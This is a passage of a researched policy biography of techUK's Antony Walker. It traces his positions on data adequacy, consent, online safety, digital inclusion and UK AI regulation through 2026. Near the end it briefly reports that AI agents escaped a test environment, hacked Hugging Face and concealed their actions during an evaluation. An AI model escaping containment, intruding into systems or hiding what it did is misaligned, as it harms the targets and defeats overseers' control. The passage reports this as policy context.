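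The lawyer Ruth Boardman, who gave evidence with him, added that other European countries saw Britain as a pragmatic, moderating voice on privacy. She said EU regulators assessing Jersey and Guernsey had raised concerns about some of the islands' laws because those laws copied British ones. Britain therefore lacked the reputation that Soley's plan depended on.

The committee agreed with Walker on the main points. In July the House of Lords European Union Committee's *Brexit* (2017) recommended that the government seek adequacy decisions and agree transitional arrangements, noting that three-quarters of Britain's cross-border data flows were with EU countries. techUK (2017) noted that the report quoted him heavily, although the committee had heard from many other witnesses. David later recalled that the people first in charge of Brexit had not understood how important data flows were, and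 that adequacy then became "a key plank of government policy". The Commission granted adequacy in June 2021. Walker's worst case did not arise, because the EU's court had upheld standard contractual clauses the year before.

### The limits of consent

In June 2019 Walker discussed privacy from the individual's perspective with Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. In the transcript, *The right to privacy (Article 8) and the digital revolution* (2019), he pointed out that consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. He said people could not give meaningful consent to every service they used, and he thought it wrong to put the whole burden of protection on them. In his view, protection would have to rely more on the other legal grounds and on the rules governing what companies did with data afterwards.

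Two other witnesses were more critical of the companies. Orla Lynskey, a law academic, described "vastly excessive data extraction" by free services and cited a supermarket app that had asked for her photos and contacts. The journalist Natasha Lomas argued that tracking was harmful in itself. When Baroness Hamwee asked Walker whether the industry was working together to make consent easier, he answered that companies should follow the regulator's guidance. This was sound legal advice, but he did not mention any joint effort by his members.

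The committee concluded that "the consent model is broken", according to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *House of Lords and House of Commons Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The committee agreed with Walker that consent was weak, but called for robust regulation and strict enforcement, whereas he had emphasised the existing framework.

### Online safety

Walker's position on online safety changed more. In a December 2017 techUK statement, he defended the platforms, arguing that they were "investing heavily" in removing harmful content and were far from complacent. The following May, two days after the government published its plans for internet safety, he appeared before a Lords inquiry into whether to regulate the internet. *The internet* (2018), from the Select Committee on Communications, contains his fullest early account of the subject.

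Walker rejected the description of the internet as a "wild west" because more than 20 years of law already applied to it. Lord Gordon replied that the committee had heard the phrase from witnesses in the advertising business. Walker also opposed removing the limits on platforms' liability for what users post. He called the change "a sledgehammer to crack a nut" because it would affect every online business with user comments. Dom Hallas, whose group Coadec represented start-ups, supported him and thought the largest platforms could cope best with more liability because they had "armies of lawyers".

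The peers pressed Walker on what he wanted instead. He distinguished clearly illegal material, such as images of child abuse, from bullying and hate speech, where he said context mattered and companies needed help deciding what was harmful. Gordon suggested that the word for such help was regulation. Walker answered that it could come through codes, or in some areas legislation, but admitted that techUK had "not come that far" in its thinking. The chairman observed that the committee was putting Walker's own question back to him.

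In April 2019 the government published a White Paper proposing a statutory duty of care, which would require platforms to protect users from harm. Carnegie UK, which had developed a proposal for such a duty, called the White Paper "a significant step". Others besides the technology industry had doubts. Nash (2019), in *Online Harms White Paper*, describes a joint letter in which the Oxford Internet Institute, Coadec and civil-liberties groups, including the Open Rights Group, opposed the approach.

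In December 2021, Walker commented on a parliamentary committee's review of the draft Online Safety Bill in techUK's *Recommendations by parliamentarians could significantly improve the draft Online Safety Bill*. He urged the government to produce a better version quickly "so that we can get this new regulation into law". He welcomed the committee's alternative to the phrase "legal but harmful" and its proposed limits on ministers' power over Ofcom. But he feared that the proposals could amount to general monitoring of users, that adding fraud to the bill would overburden Ofcom, and that strict age checks could shut young people out of services.

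techUK's unsigned paper *Removing confusing 'legal but harmful' definition for adults is the right way* later called for the government to drop the category for adults. The Online Safety Act of 2023 left out the duties on such content for adults, as the industry had wanted, but covered fraud, which Walker had argued against.

In 2026, the government was consulting on a minimum age of 16 for social media. In techUK's *Blanket social media bans will push children to less moderated platforms* (2026), Walker defended the Act as "the foundation we should be strengthening, not bypassing" and warned that bans on whole services could move children to less safe ones. A longer techUK paper, *Children Online* (2026), argued for rules based on what a service does, since games and messaging apps share many features with social media. It cited early Australian data showing that many under-16s had kept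 their access after a ban there. Constantin (2026), in *UK under-16 social media ban*, reported that some child-safety charities also thought a blanket ban could backfire.

Ministers announced the ban on 15 June, a month after Walker's statement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) reported that nine in ten parents supported a ban, and said it should take effect by a target date of spring 2027. The government chose Australia's model but planned stronger age checks, because it saw evasion as a reason for better enforcement. It also planned to restrict livestreaming and contact from strangers across a wider range of services, including games. techUK had seen a case for tougher rules on these high-risk functions, but had wanted Ofcom to judge most features service by service.

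### Digital inclusion

Walker returned to an advisory role in July 2025, when he joined the government's Digital Inclusion Action Committee. techUK (2025) announced that he would co-chair its sub-committee on industry leadership and partnership. The committee's national and local experts scrutinise and steer the government's efforts to help people excluded from digital services. BT and VodafoneThree, both techUK members, also have seats on the committee.

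The post resembles his work at the BSG, where he warned in 2008 that faster broadband could create a new digital divide. This time he sits on a government body while still working for the companies' trade association. That could help the committee secure commitments from industry, but he may also have to advise ministers on what to ask of the association's members.

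## AI policy at techUK, 2016–2026

Walker came to artificial intelligence through questions about data. In August 2016, he joined the Data Governance Working Group of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. The Royal Society's *Mr Antony Walker*, a record of his committee work, lists him as a member until March 2017 and again from January 2018 to January 2026.

The society ran the group with the British Academy, and they published its report, *Data management and use*, in June 2017. The group's overarching test for any use of data was whether it helped people to flourish. The group set four principles under that test: protect individual and collective rights, make trade-offs openly and accountably, learn from good practice, and strengthen democratic governance. It also recommended a new body to oversee the whole field and find gaps between regulators, which would keep their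 existing powers. The government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that November, and the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, set up the independent Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018. The recommended arrangement resembles the one Walker supported for AI six years later, though a committee report is weak evidence of what one member thought.

techUK held its first Digital Ethics Summit in 2017 and has held one every year since, bringing companies together with officials, academics and civil-society groups. In techUK's *Digital Ethics Summit 2026* (2026), the programme for the tenth, the association names the Ada Lovelace Institute and the government's AI Security Institute among the bodies it had called for. Others had called for similar bodies, including the Royal Society's group, so techUK's share of the credit is hard to measure. The association also concedes that other bodies have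 since closed, possibly leaving gaps.

Walker's specialist colleagues, such as Sue Daley, techUK's director for technology and innovation, and Katherine Holden, usually spoke for the association on AI. When the government published its AI White Paper in March 2023, Daley welcomed the approach on techUK's behalf and asked ministers to build up regulators' capacity and expertise.

### The AI White Paper

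The government proposed no new AI law and no AI regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles, each in its own field:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** systems should work reliably and withstand attack.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and how it reaches its results.
- **Fairness:** systems should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's legal rights.
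- **Accountability and governance:** someone identifiable should answer for what a system does.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

If a bank used AI to assess loan applications, for example, the Financial Conduct Authority would check that the system was robust, fair and transparent and that applicants could contest the outcome. The argument for this federated regulation is that the same technology carries different risks in a bank, a hospital and a clothes shop, and each regulator already knows its own field. But regulators with different powers and budgets may interpret the same five principles differently. The government therefore planned central support functions to monitor risks across the economy and help regulators act consistently. The principles would have no legal force at first, though ministers expected to give regulators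 a duty to consider them later.

### The conference of June 2023

At techUK's annual policy conference in London on 6 June, Walker criticised politicians for "talking in clichés around technology" and asked how they would carry out their plans, according to Computer Weekly's *Government and industry figures meet to discuss AI regulation*. Paul Scully, the technology minister, told him that the new technology department had spent its first 100 days putting in place a framework, earmarked investment and a consultation on AI. Scully said the department now had to "deliver, deliver, deliver", but largely left open how it would do so.

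Microsoft, a major investor in ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, was the conference's headline sponsor, and its president, Brad Smith, gave a keynote. He wanted separate rules for AI applications, the models underneath them and the data centres that run them, and thought the rules for models would probably include a safety review or licensing. That was stricter than the White Paper's light approach, though licensing can suit a large company, which can bear the cost more easily than a new rival. Bea Longworth of the chip company Nvidia described a consensus among techUK members that the government had found "a very balanced middle ground" between the EU and the United States.

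Lucy Powell, who spoke for the Labour opposition on digital policy, called the White Paper a "damp squib" and complained that regulators were scrambling to build capacity without clear direction or a clear division of responsibilities. Walker made a similar complaint about regulators a week later, but Powell used hers to argue for a more interventionist government. Darren Jones, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons business committee, wanted employers to consult workers before and during the introduction of AI.

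### Walker's evidence on the White Paper

On 13 June Walker spoke to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers. His statement, in Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023), is his most detailed public account of how Britain should regulate AI.

Walker thought the White Paper had come out at an awkward moment, just as ChatGPT was showing what generative AI could do, and that confidence in the paper had become shaky. But he considered its starting point positive. He thought the federated approach was "certainly right" because AI was a general-purpose technology that would spread widely and change quickly, so many different regulators would have to deal with its risks.

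He then turned to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other companies build their products. He said everybody kept coming back to whether "more fundamental harder regulation" at the centre of the system had a role in dealing with them. He judged the White Paper "behind the debate already" on this point. He said the policy would need a good deal of revision as it went along, but he didn't say that Parliament should pass harder regulation.

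He also took up the question of whether AI regulation was a marathon or a sprint. People who had worked on it for years thought it a marathon, he said, but the best marathon runners are so fast that most people would have to sprint to keep up. If the government wanted to show that its approach could work, it had to move quickly. He asked for five things:

1. Ministers should separate the risks by timescale. The debate was mixing immediate problems, such as deepfakes and biased data, with medium-term challenges and with long-term ones that were "potentially hypothetical, but incredibly serious".
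2. They should release money for regulators and for the new central function.
3. They should define the roles of the main public bodies: the AI Council, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the new Foundation Model Taskforce.
4. They should work out with regulators how to put the principles into practice, since the law defined some of them well and others not.
5. They should include academics and civil society in the international AI summit planned for later that year. If governments talked only to industry, he warned, the room would lack the expertise it needed.

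The last request is notable from the deputy head of an industry body, because it would have reduced his own members' influence at the summit. The first, to sort risks by timescale, might have stopped distant dangers from crowding out present harms, or it might have given ministers a reason to delay action on the distant ones.

### Replies at the same session

David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, took up Walker's metaphor. He thought the companies had been sprinting to market over the previous six months while regulators and standards bodies kept to a marathon pace, and that the task was to close the gap between them.

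Leslie's main objection was that the White Paper treated five very different principles alike. Regulators could enforce fairness through the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act, and safety through many statutes, but transparency, accountability and redress had no comparable basis in law. Walker had noticed the same unevenness but thought it could be worked through with regulators, while Leslie saw a need for targeted legislation. Leslie also objected that the government treated the private sector as one block, although small firms often depended on a few very large ones. He wanted the producers of the largest models to be legally responsible for what those models produced. He cited a survey by his institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 62% of respondents said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI.

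Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, asked whether the framework covered the whole economy, whether regulators could enforce it and whether it would arrive in time. To illustrate the gaps in coverage, she used the example of software that sorts job applicants. No regulator has specific responsibility for recruitment, so a rejected candidate would have to rely on equality and data protection law, which she considered weakly enforced. Many regulators also could not require a company to open its system to a technical audit, and most looked at how businesses used AI but not at how developers built it. The government expected the first version of the framework to take at least a year, which she thought too slow.

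Bennett and Walker agreed on speed and funding. Recruitment is the harder example for Walker's position, because extra money for regulators doesn't help in a field that has none.

Some industry witnesses were also less confident than Walker. Roger Taylor, an adviser to the consultancy Accenture, accepted the principles and the case against rushing to legislate but did not think the plan would work. He argued that regulators with new duties and too few resources would do the job badly, and that the resulting uncertainty would deter responsible companies while careless ones went ahead. Sulabh Soral of Deloitte supported the White Paper and warned that heavy regulation would help the largest companies, but said his firm's risk specialists doubted regulators would co-ordinate without a legal obligation. In a survey of the parliamentary group's community, just over half of respondents agreed with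 the government that its approach was proportionate and struck the right balance.

The government met some of Walker's requests. It held the summit in November 2023, turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2024 promised £10 million to help regulators build their AI skills. The federated system still had no statutory basis when the Conservatives left office that July.

### Copyright and AI training

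In December 2024 the new Labour government proposed letting developers train AI on copyright works unless the owners opted out. techUK favoured a broadly similar exception for data mining. Walker was the contact for techUK's statement on copyright and AI, issued in May 2025 at the height of the dispute, but the position was the association's, not his alone.

Musicians, authors and publishers replied that an opt-out would let companies take their work without permission or payment and leave creators to police its use. The House of Lords voted repeatedly that spring to make developers disclose which works they had used. Ministers resisted, and Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025 without that duty, though the Act required the government to report on the issue. The dispute continued into 2026. Osborne Clarke's May legal round-up, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists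 a government response to a report on AI and copyright.

### The promised law

Labour went into the 2024 election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The previous government had said it might consider binding measures but had no short-term plans for them, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative programme, repeated Labour's commitment but did not name an AI bill.

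No AI bill followed. In March 2026, Lewis Silkin's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026) described Britain as "still in testing mode" on AI regulation and cited a Financial Times report that the next King's Speech was unlikely to include a bill. Jones (2026) confirmed in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* that the speech on 13 May did not include one. The government instead spread AI measures across other legislation, as DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) explained. For instance, the Regulating for Growth Bill would allow regulatory sandboxes, where businesses can test products under supervision while regulators suspend particular rules.

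The next day, techUK (2026) responded to each bill in the programme but did not mention the absence of an AI law. It was most enthusiastic about the sandboxes, which it thought could be extended to AI, but warned that some earlier ones had not been useful. It asked for clear entry criteria and a way to make successful trials permanent. Walker commented on the programme as a whole and did not mention AI. He welcomed its focus on "pro-growth regulation" and said the "reality of delivery" would decide whether the programme succeeded, much the same point he had made to Scully three years earlier.

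Policy Connect, a cross-party think tank, took the opposite view of the programme. It considered sandboxes useful but "not a substitute" for legislation, and argued that a government had to be willing to legislate on AI if it wanted to lead in the field.

Meanwhile, techUK was working on voluntary standards for AI assurance, the testing and auditing of AI systems to give buyers and the public evidence for trusting them. In June 2026 the government backed a new AI Assurance Consortium, and techUK took charge of its industry advisory group, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The consortium's first tasks include a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics for people who work in AI assurance. The internet codes Walker had worked on at the Broadband Stakeholder Group were also voluntary.

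### Severe risks and frontier models

Walker's most direct comment on severe risks from advanced AI is still in his 2023 evidence, where he called the most serious long-term risks hypothetical and wanted the government to describe them explicitly. He did not say how likely they were, whether developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, or whether the state should be able to stop a release.

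He returned to the subject briefly when he opened the Digital Ethics Summit on 3 December 2025. According to techUK's *Unpacking the Digital Ethics Summit 2025* (2025), he credited the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, with critical work in evaluating frontier models, the most capable systems. He also observed that the vocabulary had moved from "safety to security" and from "principles to compliance", and argued that this made ethical foresight more important. He then interviewed the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who described assurance as a way to build the trust that AI adoption depends on. Daley sat on a later panel that warned against rushed legislation, but techUK's summary does not attribute the warning to any individual panellist. Three months later Walker chaired a session with the Conservative technology spokesman, Ben Spencer, at techUK's policy conference.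 techUK's published account (2026) covers only Spencer's views.

Walker had wanted ministers to treat risks on different timescales differently, but events in 2026 made present and hypothetical risks harder to separate. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), reported that AI agents from an OpenAI model had escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation that summer, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and taken steps to hide what they had done. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement.

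Two parliamentary committees found fault with the existing arrangements that autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the federated system in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It said that many regulators dealt with some AI harms, but no single body co-ordinated them, and the gaps left some people without redress. The committee also thought that AI developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses using their technology, a concern Leslie had raised in 2023.

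In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identified ten gaps. For example, there was no statutory power to examine models before release, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt deployment. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary co-operation, which does not guarantee access to new models or action when the institute disagrees with a developer's assessment. Walker had thought the White Paper was behind the debate in this area, and more money for sector regulators would not close these gaps.

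In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In a September letter to the business committee, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers power to make some AI safety regulations, mainly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it by October, according to Rough.

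The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, whose general direction techUK had welcomed in May, came closest to creating a new power over frontier AI. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it investigate AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026), and at the end of the month Burnham was still promising to pass it.

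For frontier AI in general, the government put an international agreement first. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact". Its four guardrails are human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. On 2 December, the day techUK's programme listed Walker as opening the tenth ethics summit, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that dedicated domestic legislation would come only after such an agreement.

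The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further on 7 December, telling the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). The business committee had also recognised that most leading developers were American or Chinese and beyond Britain's jurisdiction, but it wanted targeted domestic legislation alongside an international convention.
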